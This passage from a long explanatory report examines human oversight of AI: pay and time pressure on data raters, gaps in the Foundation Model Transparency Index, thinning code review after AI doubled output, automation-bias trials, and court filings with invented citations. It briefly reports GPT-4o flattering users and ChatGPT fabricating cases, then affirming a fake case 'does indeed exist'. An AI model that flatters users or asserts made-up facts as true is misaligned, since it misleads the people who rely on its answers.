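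Specialists can earn much more. OpenAI and the labelling company Handshake AI are paying 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers at least $50 an hour to simulate work in hundreds of occupations, from soil science to commercial flying, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026). Handshake reviews each submission twice and OpenAI reviews it once more before using it for training, which is far more checking than InstructGPT's rankings received.

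### Time limits, instructions and expertise

Contractors often set an "average estimated time" for each task. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of respondents had to meet such times, and more than half of these said the times were often too short to do the work accurately. One woman who checks facts for Google through the staffing firm Digitive gets five minutes per task. A worker at Telus, another contractor, described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours, and getting no extra pay for taking longer.

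Payment rules can also reward a particular result. On a project for the platform Outlier, workers had two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving and earned nothing if they failed. This gave workers who were running out of time a good reason to report doubtful cases as successes.

Workers also commonly complained about their instructions. A fact checker in Florida said the instructions were often revised three or four times in quick succession. A GlobalLogic worker had become skilled at judging accuracy, tone and relevance when her tasks changed without warning. She now does something different every day. Among respondents, 46% said that several times a week or more, they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

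A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover the range of answers to be rated. That target is reasonable for spotting broken links, but less so for choosing between two acceptable answers, where InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. If a contractor measures accuracy against an answer key, raters can reach 97% only by learning what the person who wrote it would choose. Their ratings will then agree closely, mostly because they are all copying that person's taste.

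Google also changed what raters should do when they lack expertise. Its raters used to skip prompts on subjects such as coding or mathematics if they couldn't judge them, as OpenAI had generally told InstructGPT's raters to do. In December 2024, TechCrunch obtained new guidelines that told raters not to "skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They were to rate the parts they understood and note their lack of expertise. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format.

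One argument for the change is that if raters skip every difficult prompt, the developer learns nothing about how its model handles them. Google can use the notes to analyse the ratings of these prompts separately, but if it doesn't, a neatly formatted wrong answer can earn a good score. Sending the prompts to specialists would avoid both problems, but contractors don't always use the specialists they have. A worker with a doctorate told the union's researchers that the company had recruited experts in areas of biology, then gave them mostly the same work as people without advanced degrees.

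### How haste changes the training signal

Suppose a contractor gives raters the airline's fare rules and asks them to compare the two refund replies. Raters who look up the rule choose the cautious reply 90% of the time. The others go by how the replies sound and choose it 27% of the time. If a fraction c of raters look up the rule, the cautious reply wins with probability

0.90c + 0.27(1 − c)

If raters have enough time that 80% of them check, 77% prefer the cautious reply, and a reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula scores it 1.2 points higher than the reply with the false promise. If the contractor shortens the task and only 30% check, 46% prefer the cautious reply, and the reward model scores the reply with the false promise higher. The ranking reverses when fewer than about 37% check.

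The numbers are invented, but they show why haste can be worse than carelessness. In Wu's experiment, random errors narrowed the gap between answers but could reverse it only if they affected more than half of the labels. Hurried raters err in the same direction, towards whatever looks good at a glance, so hiring more of them on the same terms would not help.

Time limits also affect which answers get rated. A third of the union's respondents skipped tasks or passed them on every week because the estimated time was too short. They presumably avoid the long and difficult tasks, so a reward model would have the least data on the answers that are hardest to judge.

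Changing the instructions for raters causes trouble if the developer mixes old and new ratings. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the confident reply under the first version, but only 30% do after a revision that stresses caution. With equal numbers of ratings from each version, the overall preference is 55%, which puts the confident reply 0.2 points ahead on a log-odds scale and reflects neither version of the instructions. The developer can prevent this by storing the version number with every rating and dropping the outdated ones, but it will have paid for ratings it can't use.

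Some hurried raters let a chatbot do the work. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes Brazilians who checked posts for Meta through the contractor Appen. They had to classify 40 posts an hour, or one every 90 seconds, to earn $3.50, and they often turned to ChatGPT for help. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a 404 Media report that trainers working for OpenAI had also cheated with AI. In such cases, the developer gets a chatbot's judgement instead of the human judgement it paid for. If many raters consult the same chatbot, they will share its mistakes, and their agreement will make the ratings look more reliable than they are.

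### Who answers for the raters

The dispute over responsibility for contract workers is older than Gemini. In January 2023, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed that OpenAI had used outsourced workers in Kenya to make ChatGPT less toxic. They worked for Sama, a San Francisco contractor, and earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023). OpenAI confirmed that the workers had helped develop a tool that tags problematic content. Their labels taught software to recognise harmful text rather than ranking a chatbot's answers, but the contractual arrangement was similar. Complaints about outsourcing firms in Kenya have continued. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that assesses working conditions, describes workers' allegations against Sama and others,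 which include mental harm and risks of forced labour.

The union's February 2025 complaint concerned Ricardo Levario, who led a team of super raters at GlobalLogic. After he circulated a survey about pay and conditions, GlobalLogic allegedly banned discussion of wages in its online social spaces while allowing other topics unrelated to work. It then fired him for breaking the rule. Google, which is owned by Alphabet, responded that "these individuals are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" and that Hitachi was responsible for their working conditions. It also said it audits suppliers against a code of conduct. GlobalLogic did not immediately comment.

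In August 2025, more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). Workers allege that the job cuts were part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions.

Raters with such complaints do have a forum in Bovens's sense. The National Labor Relations Board, a US federal agency, can investigate an employer and order it to change a policy or reinstate a worker with back pay. Eidelson notes that the board had also ruled that Alphabet controlled two other groups of contract staff closely enough to count as their employer, a finding Alphabet is contesting in court. But the board deals with labour rights, so it would not decide whether five minutes was enough to check a fact, or whether anyone should have used the resulting ratings.

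Confidentiality makes it hard for contract raters to raise questions about their work elsewhere. Dias found that data-work platforms often give projects nicknames instead of naming the client, and that workers commonly have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Training materials are confidential too. A Digitive worker complained to the union's researchers that these agreements prevent people from describing their experience when they apply for other jobs. Silliman Bhattacharjee, in *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence*, criticizes the agreements for operating through fear and self-censorship. Secrecy also creates a practical problem for developers, because a rater who notices a contradiction in the instructions can't warn a client whose name they don't know.

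### What the Transparency Index measures

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, university researchers regularly try to measure what developers disclose about foundation models, which are large models that can be adapted to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third and latest edition. It scores companies out of 100, using 100 indicators, each with a definition and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its distribution and use.

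The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their flagship models. Seven did, including Google and OpenAI. The researchers compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic, from public information. They then let the companies respond to the scores and clarify their practices.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
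| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The 17-point fall in the average score since 2024 overstates how much companies have cut back on disclosure. According to the project's official page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy. They also added four low-scoring companies. Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each, and Alibaba and DeepSeek roughly 30. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

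Some companies became less open. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, while OpenAI lost 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. The last three belong to a middle group whose average score was 36. Anthropic disclosed almost everything that OpenAI did, and more. IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored 95. Wan and colleagues infer from this spread that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company prioritizes it, not on industry-wide pressure.

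Only three of the 100 indicators deal directly with the people who produce training data. Companies have to name their five largest sources of new human-generated data, give the instructions for each, and explain how they pay the workers, where the workers are and what protections they have. Another indicator covers whether users can submit feedback and whether the company summarises it. A developer could therefore score 97 without disclosing anything about its raters. A company can also do well on labour by using no human labour to create training data, and when scores rose in 2024, part of the new information came from companies clarifying that they used none.

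Big technology companies usually don't reveal which data-work firms they use, Dias writes, citing the Index. Outsiders have had to identify the firms themselves. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), an investigation by the Dutch nonprofit SOMO, linked Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia to at least 30 such firms, 18 of which supply Amazon. A list of suppliers helps a labour inspector find the workplace but doesn't help anyone judge the ratings.

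### Five facts about the ratings

To judge ratings, an outsider would need to know how many raters there were, how the developer chose them, what instructions they had, how often they agreed and how the developer settled disagreements. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT covers all five at least partly, while the Index's definitions mention only the instructions.

| Point | OpenAI on InstructGPT | Included in the Index's definitions |
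|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | About 40 | No |
| Selection | Partly by agreement with OpenAI's researchers | No |
| Instructions | Aims and their order of priority | Yes |
| Agreement | 72.6% among training raters | No |
| Disagreements | Researchers answered hard cases in a chat room, and most comparisons had one rater | No |

Because OpenAI disclosed how it selected its raters and how many it used, readers can see that 72.6% may be higher than an ordinary group would have reached, and they can ask whether 40 people were enough.

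Most of what the public knows about Google's raters comes from sources other than Google. A union provided the figure of 1,800, a news site reported the rule about skipping prompts, and workers described the time limits. This information is valuable but patchy, and it covers the worst moments more than the normal routine. It also lacks figures that only the developer can calculate, such as how often two raters agreed about the same answer.

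Developers publish more about tests of finished models than about how they trained them. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks, but that training data is among the topics they are most secretive about. For example, OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra on errors that users had flagged shows how the company checked the model, but not whose ratings the model had learned from.

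### Published rules and unpublished feedback

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave, which is different from disclosing the instructions given to data workers. The Index also separates the two, with one indicator for permitted and prohibited model behaviour and another for data workers' instructions.

A published rule gives people a standard to hold the company to. When GPT-4o flattered its users in April 2025, anyone could point out that the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. But they could not have learned from the document about the user ratings that probably contributed to the problem. A model learns from the feedback it gets, even when that feedback contradicts the published rule.

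Anthropic's constitution is more closely connected to training, because Kutasov and colleagues gave it to Claude to refer to when rewriting example answers. Readers can judge whether a principle in the constitution is sound, but they would need to see the examples to know how Claude interpreted it.

Anthropic published human feedback data in HH-RLHF, which let Wu compare new participants' choices with the original ones. Access to UltraFeedback's data also let people find its scoring bug, which even a detailed statement of intended behaviour would not have exposed.

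### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information private. The case for trade secrecy is strongest for instructions, because a rival could quickly copy a company's hard-won decisions about what makes an answer good. Screening tests have similar value, though a developer could say that it uses nurses to rate medical answers without publishing the test they took. Competitors could roughly estimate the budget from the number of raters, but would learn little else. An agreement rate contains nothing to copy, and OpenAI has published such rates twice, for InstructGPT's raters in 2022 and for clinicians in 2025. How a company resolves disagreements, whether by taking an average, following the majority or asking a senior rater, is hardly a trade secret.

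Privacy is a reason to withhold raters' names, health information and individual answers, but an outsider needs none of these for any of the five points. A detailed breakdown of a group as small as 40 might identify someone, but broader categories would prevent that. Privacy is a weak reason for agreements that stop raters from describing their own working conditions.

Some instructions could be misused if they were published. Someone who knew exactly which requests a model should refuse could word a dangerous request so that the model answers it. Dishonest applicants could use a leaked screening test to get work they aren't qualified for. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, told the union's researchers that platforms similarly say they don't explain suspensions because they want to deter scammers. She objects that honest workers then lose their income without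 learning why. The risk of misuse justifies withholding test questions and the most sensitive examples, but not the general instructions. Publishing the number of raters or how often they agree carries no such risk.

None of these reasons applies to the agreement rate, which is the easiest figure to publish once a developer has had two people rate the same answers. Developers may instead leave it out from embarrassment, because a low rate, like that of the three psychiatrists, looks bad even when the raters have sound reasons to differ. A developer may also have no rate to publish because it collects only one rating per answer to save money, and that would be worth disclosing too.

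Even when secrecy is justified, a developer could let an independent auditor read the full instructions and compare a sample of ratings under a confidentiality agreement. This would protect the developer's methods while letting an outsider judge them. Courts can order a company to disclose such evidence, but only after somebody has brought a case.

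## What a software company's doubled output shows about human review

Raters judge a model's answers during training. Once people use the model at work, reviewers have to judge its output item by item, and the errors they miss usually leave no trace. Software companies have better records than most workplaces because their tools log who proposed each code change, who approved it and whether anyone later undid it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such logs to study a mid-sized company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed. The logs cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026.

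### How code review works

To change a program, a developer edits a separate copy of the code and then opens a pull request, which is a request for colleagues to accept the change. A colleague reads the edited lines, may comment or ask for corrections, and approves the change. Someone then merges it into the main version. If the change causes problems, a developer can revert it, which means undoing it with another pull request.

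He and his colleagues measured output as pull requests per active developer per month. To measure review effort, they counted the pull requests that someone other than the author had reviewed, and separated reviews with a written comment, which they call substantive, from silent approvals. Their main measure of quality was the share of pull requests that were reverts.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
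|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company hit its target in the tenth month. Developers do not seem to have inflated their output by splitting work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues estimate that AI's contribution was between a 1.5-fold increase and the full 2.09-fold one. The range is wide because much of the rise in early 2026 occurred among users and non-users of AI at the same time.

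### Where the extra reviewing went

More developers were also active, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved about twice as many changes without comment.

For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now had 310. Based on the shares in the table, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to 65, so people were reviewing more than before. But the number that no person had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

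A reviewer may read a simple change closely, find nothing to say, and approve it without comment. The log looks the same when a reviewer approves a change without reading it, so it shows who approved the change but not what they checked.

Reviewers still scrutinised AI's code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, and allowed for size, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. But changes across the whole company got less review. Among changes with substantive review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before volumes rose and at least 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass human reviewers, including through automatic approval.

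Other organisations show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 of them, mostly prominent AI developers. Compared with the rate for all changes in early 2024, reviewers by June 2026 were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes and 46% as many on other changes. Wordier code may explain part of the drop. But people also reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

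Whether AI reviewers can fill the gap depends on what they need to know. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports detection rates from 0% to 100% in small experiments with planted bugs. The arithmetic alone reveals the error in a tax calculation that applies one flat rate instead of several brackets, but a reviewer must know the industry's convention to see that a function estimates interest rates by the wrong method. In each of five reviews of that function, AI questioned an assumption about how the data were sorted, missed the wrong method and declared the code correct.

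### What a revert rate misses

Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end of the study than at the start. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable, since a large increase in broken code would have forced developers to revert much of it.

But a revert happens only when somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. If a change crashes the airline's refund page, someone will revert it within the hour. Suppose instead that a developer merges code that counts the refund deadline from the wrong date, and one customer in 200 loses a refund they were owed. If most of those customers assume the airline knows its own rules, the fault could survive for years. By the time anyone finds it, other code may depend on it, so the developer will write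 a fix instead of reverting the change.

He and colleagues estimate that, at the usage levels of April 2026, AI raised bug-fix pull requests per developer 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests of all kinds. They had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they can't tell whether developers were fixing new faults in AI-written code or working through older bugs. In the week after merging an AI-labelled change, its author opened a bug fix in the same project 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, which suggests that these developers were mostly just busier. This comparison would miss faults that surfaced after that week or that a colleague repaired.

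The share also doesn't show the number of reverts. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold by the same estimate, and customers are affected by the number of faults, not the percentage.

Maintenance problems take even longer to appear. Code can work but be needlessly complicated, which makes every later change slower. If AI wrote it and the reviewer approved it without reading it, nobody at the company may understand it. He and his colleagues cite other research that found rising complexity and a weaker sense of ownership, and they say their own measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability. People who read less code will also probably notice fewer faults in it, so a steady revert rate could mean that quality held steady or that people missed more faults.

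### From written code to released software

Merged code also has to be released before anyone uses it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With every generation of tools combined, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits, which are small saved batches of changes. They worked on 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users install.

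Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps. In their model, each stage combines the work that arrives, X, with human effort, H. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. If both count equally, an assumption made here to keep the sum simple, the output of a stage is

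(½ · X⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With X and H both at 1, output is 1. If AI raises X to 2.5 and people work no more than before, output rises by 23%. Even with unlimited code, it would rise by only 26%.

The estimates fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a release may now contain more changes than it used to. Data from four app marketplaces are stronger evidence. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people just haven't found them yet.

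### Automation bias

Reviewers who do look at an output can still miss its flaws because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, even when other information contradicts it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation. It varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

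Experimenters measure automation bias by planting errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. For half of them, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, against 90.5% for the physicians with sound recommendations. These averages include the cases without planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, physicians who saw a wrong recommendation still reached the right diagnosis about 62% of the time. Because both groups had the same time limit, the trial doesn't show how many more errors they would have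 caught without one.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

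Even a little extra work can discourage people from objecting. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report*, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took more effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Code reviewers face the same incentive, since approving takes a click and objecting means writing an explanation. So do lawyers, some of whom have filed AI-generated citations without looking them up.

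The evidence is mixed on whether an AI's explanations help reviewers catch its errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that showing an AI's reasons does not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. But in a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians were better at finding and correcting a model's errors when it explained the reasoning behind a diagnosis. An explanation probably helps most when the reviewer can check it against something. If a chatbot quotes the fare rule, the airline's employee can look it up, but an explanation of why bereaved customers deserve flexibility makes the answer sound more convincing without giving the employee anything to check.

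Warnings have shown some promise. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's, although the margin of error runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which cue worked because the physicians got them all together. The ratings came from three other language models, so an error that all three missed would have received a green light.

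*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. All four studies that didn't find the bias used experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs. That is a good reason not to apply the worst figures to every profession, although the physicians in Pakistan were also doing something close to their normal work.

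Human review can be very effective under the right conditions. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone checking a note can often compare it with a recording or their own memory of the appointment. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the page is wrong.

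### The arithmetic of missed errors

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 2% of them contain an error, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors. There are 20 errors, the reviewer catches 12, and eight get through. In general,

missed errors = N · e · (1 − c)

where N is the number of outputs, e is the error rate and c is the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Here review lowers the error rate from 2% to about 0.8%, which may be fine for product descriptions and is alarming for drug doses.

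If output doubles and the reviewer, with half as much time for each item, catches only 40% of the errors, 24 get through. A model with half the error rate would reduce that to 12, which is still more than the original eight.

If people review only 68% of the 1,000 outputs, as at the company that He and colleagues studied, about 12 of the 20 errors get through, assuming the other outputs are equally error-prone and no AI reviewer stops them. If people review every output, a second person who independently catches 60% of what the first missed would reduce the remaining errors from eight to about three. But if both tend to overlook the same things, the second may catch almost none of them.

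The catch rate is the hardest of these numbers to measure. An organisation could plant known errors among the outputs, as the experimenters did, and remove them before release. If reviewers caught 30 out of 50, the estimate would be 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a programming course that plants small, realistic bugs in AI-generated code so that students get used to inspecting it.

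Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors at work than in experiments. The physicians saw an error in half of their cases and the radiologists in 30% of the later mammograms, but only 2% of the outputs in this example are faulty. Ten correct suggestions in a row were meant to be enough to win the radiologists' trust.

### Three places to put the reviewer

An organisation can also change what it asks the reviewer to do. In *Beyond the Principle*, a paper for the information-systems conference AMCIS, Ozturk and Hartzel (2026) examined how eight organisations arranged human oversight of generative AI. They found three recurring arrangements: users check the AI's recommendations, people do the core work while AI contributes at set checkpoints, or AI carries out a sequence of steps while people supervise at certain gates and handle exceptions. The points that follow about the reviewer's authority,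 time and information are inferences from those definitions, applied to the airline's refunds.

If the AI recommends a decision on each refund claim, the employee who checks it can reject any recommendation. But the time they have for each claim depends on the length of the queue, and they see a finished answer without having read the customer's file. They also have to look up the fare rules themselves, and people tend to avoid such extra effort.

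With checkpoints, the employee handles the claim and uses AI for particular tasks, such as finding the relevant rule or drafting the letter. The employee knows the case before seeing the AI's work, controls the whole decision, and has time to make it because deciding claims is their job. This approach saves the airline the least labour.

In an AI-led process, the system reads the claim, looks up the booking and pays or refuses it. An employee sees only claims that reach a gate, for example those above $500 or those the system marks as unusual. The employee can stop these claims and may have plenty of time for each one, but has to rely on the information the system passes on. A wrongly refused claim for $200 never reaches an employee. The software company moved toward this kind of process when it let changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

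Ozturk and Hartzel argue that no single arrangement suits every task. Similarly, He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, set targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

A reviewer's job title doesn't determine how much power they have. IAPP's *Human in the loop in AI risk management*, from an association of privacy professionals, asks whether the person can override the tool or can only observe and report a failure. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) sets a high standard for state employees by requiring someone responsible to check that the facts are right and the content suits its purpose, and to be "willing to stand behind" it. An employee who has read the file and can refuse to sign can reasonably give that assurance, but one who has a minute per item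 and no access to the sources is mostly there to take the blame.

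## Court filings with invented citations

A lawyer who signs a court filing in the United States vouches for its statements about the law, even if a colleague or a chatbot drafted it. Most legal arguments depend on earlier court decisions, which lawyers cite so that readers can find them. If a chatbot invents a decision, anyone who looks it up can discover the error, and the signature on the filing usually identifies who is responsible.

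### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim, saying Mata had filed it too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He had practised only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was a "super search engine".

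Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions opinion, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), describes what happened next. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and the chatbot made them up. One invented decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint that the airline kept him off an overbooked flight. Its citation, 925 F.3d 1339, refers to page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series, where a different case appears.

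Schwartz confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases through the firm's research service. He also looked for the full text of *Varghese* but could not find it, and he told nobody. Schwartz was not admitted to the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar and did not look up any of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years.

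Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions they could not find. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. The judge also searched for the decisions, then ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation, then signed an affidavit to which Schwartz had attached excerpts written by ChatGPT. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist". The trust he describes is a plain example of automation bias, but by then he had strong evidence that it was misplaced.

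Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. They also had to write to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of a fake opinion, as the ABA Journal reported in *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and he wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem in March. He punished them for bad faith, which in LoDuca's case included signing without making any inquiry. In a passage quoted by Legal Dive, he explained that a poor inquiry might merely have been unreasonable.

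### Why responsibility is clear

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing, or later argues from it, certifies that its legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing that law. They must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Castel held that a fake opinion is not existing law. The rule also makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. The court did not need to decide whether OpenAI was also at fault.

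A court filing is on record, and opposing lawyers have good reason to check it. They may win if the other side's authorities are fake, and they may also be paid for exposing them. Barago (2026) writes in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* that several courts have awarded fees to lawyers who identified such errors. Law360 reports in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* that a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer who had filed false citations to pay nearly $39,000 to those who uncovered them.

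Opposing lawyers have a reason to look for errors in a court filing and can look up its citations. The judge can then demand an explanation and impose a penalty. The airline customer who asked about a refund had no such help. He had reason to trust the company's reply, and nobody was being paid to prove it wrong.

### What the count of cases shows

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags information. On the database's website, *AI Hallucination Cases*, he says he generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that a party relied on material that an AI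 system made up. An opponent's accusation is usually not enough.

A fake citation enters Charlotin's database only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin learns of the decision. His coverage is best for the United States, where court information is more accessible. When the software company Vaquill (2026) checked in October, 1,492 of the database's 2,184 cases (68%) were American. That share reflects access to records as well as lawyers' behaviour, so it is not proof that American lawyers are more careless than others.

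Charlotin counts 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a fall of 19%. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, which is plausible because a chatbot that searches real court records before it answers is less likely to invent a case. Lawyers are also using AI more. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is rising while fake citations fall, each use has become less likely to put a fake citation in a filing, because either the tools have improved or people are checking more.

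Delayed reporting accounts for part of the decline. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but held only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions concerned earlier decisions. If Charlotin eventually finds another 59 cases from the third quarter, that quarter will match the second quarter's current total. The fourth-quarter count is even more likely to grow, since it covers less than eight weeks.

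Sanctions may also have frightened lawyers into checking their citations. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could test this, because better models should reduce errors in both groups, while fear of professional discipline should mainly affect lawyers. However, the quarterly totals combine the two groups. Some of the fall could also come from judges who no longer write about fake citations, or from a shift towards errors that are harder to see.

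A British count, by contrast, has risen. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 entries on 28 October, up from 76 on 3 September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026). Lee had expected technology to have largely solved the problem by now, but writes, "I was proved wrong". His list includes suspected and disputed cases, and it can grow when he discovers old decisions, so it does not refute Charlotin's explanation. The worldwide fall is probably real, but smaller than the quarterly figures suggest.

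### Lawyers and people who represent themselves

Most of the people in Charlotin's database are not lawyers. More than 800 of the decisions involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks, who writes for Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes US court records. In the British collection, Lee provisionally classifies 64% of entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer, 18% as involving lawyers, and the rest as mixed or unclear. Neither set of figures shows which group makes more errors per filing, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI.

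Rule 11 applies to both lawyers and people who represent themselves, but courts expect less of those without legal training. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock*, a Delaware judge searched a legal database for a quotation from a self-represented man's motion and found it only in the motion itself. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) held that such citations are sanctionable even when the person has no lawyer, but noted that the state's judges traditionally allow self-represented people some latitude. This latitude is reasonable because many of them use a chatbot because they have no other adviser, and they have no professional licence to lose.

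Lawyers can also rely on AI without setting out to use it. A senior crown prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). The precedent reportedly came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

### When several lawyers share the work

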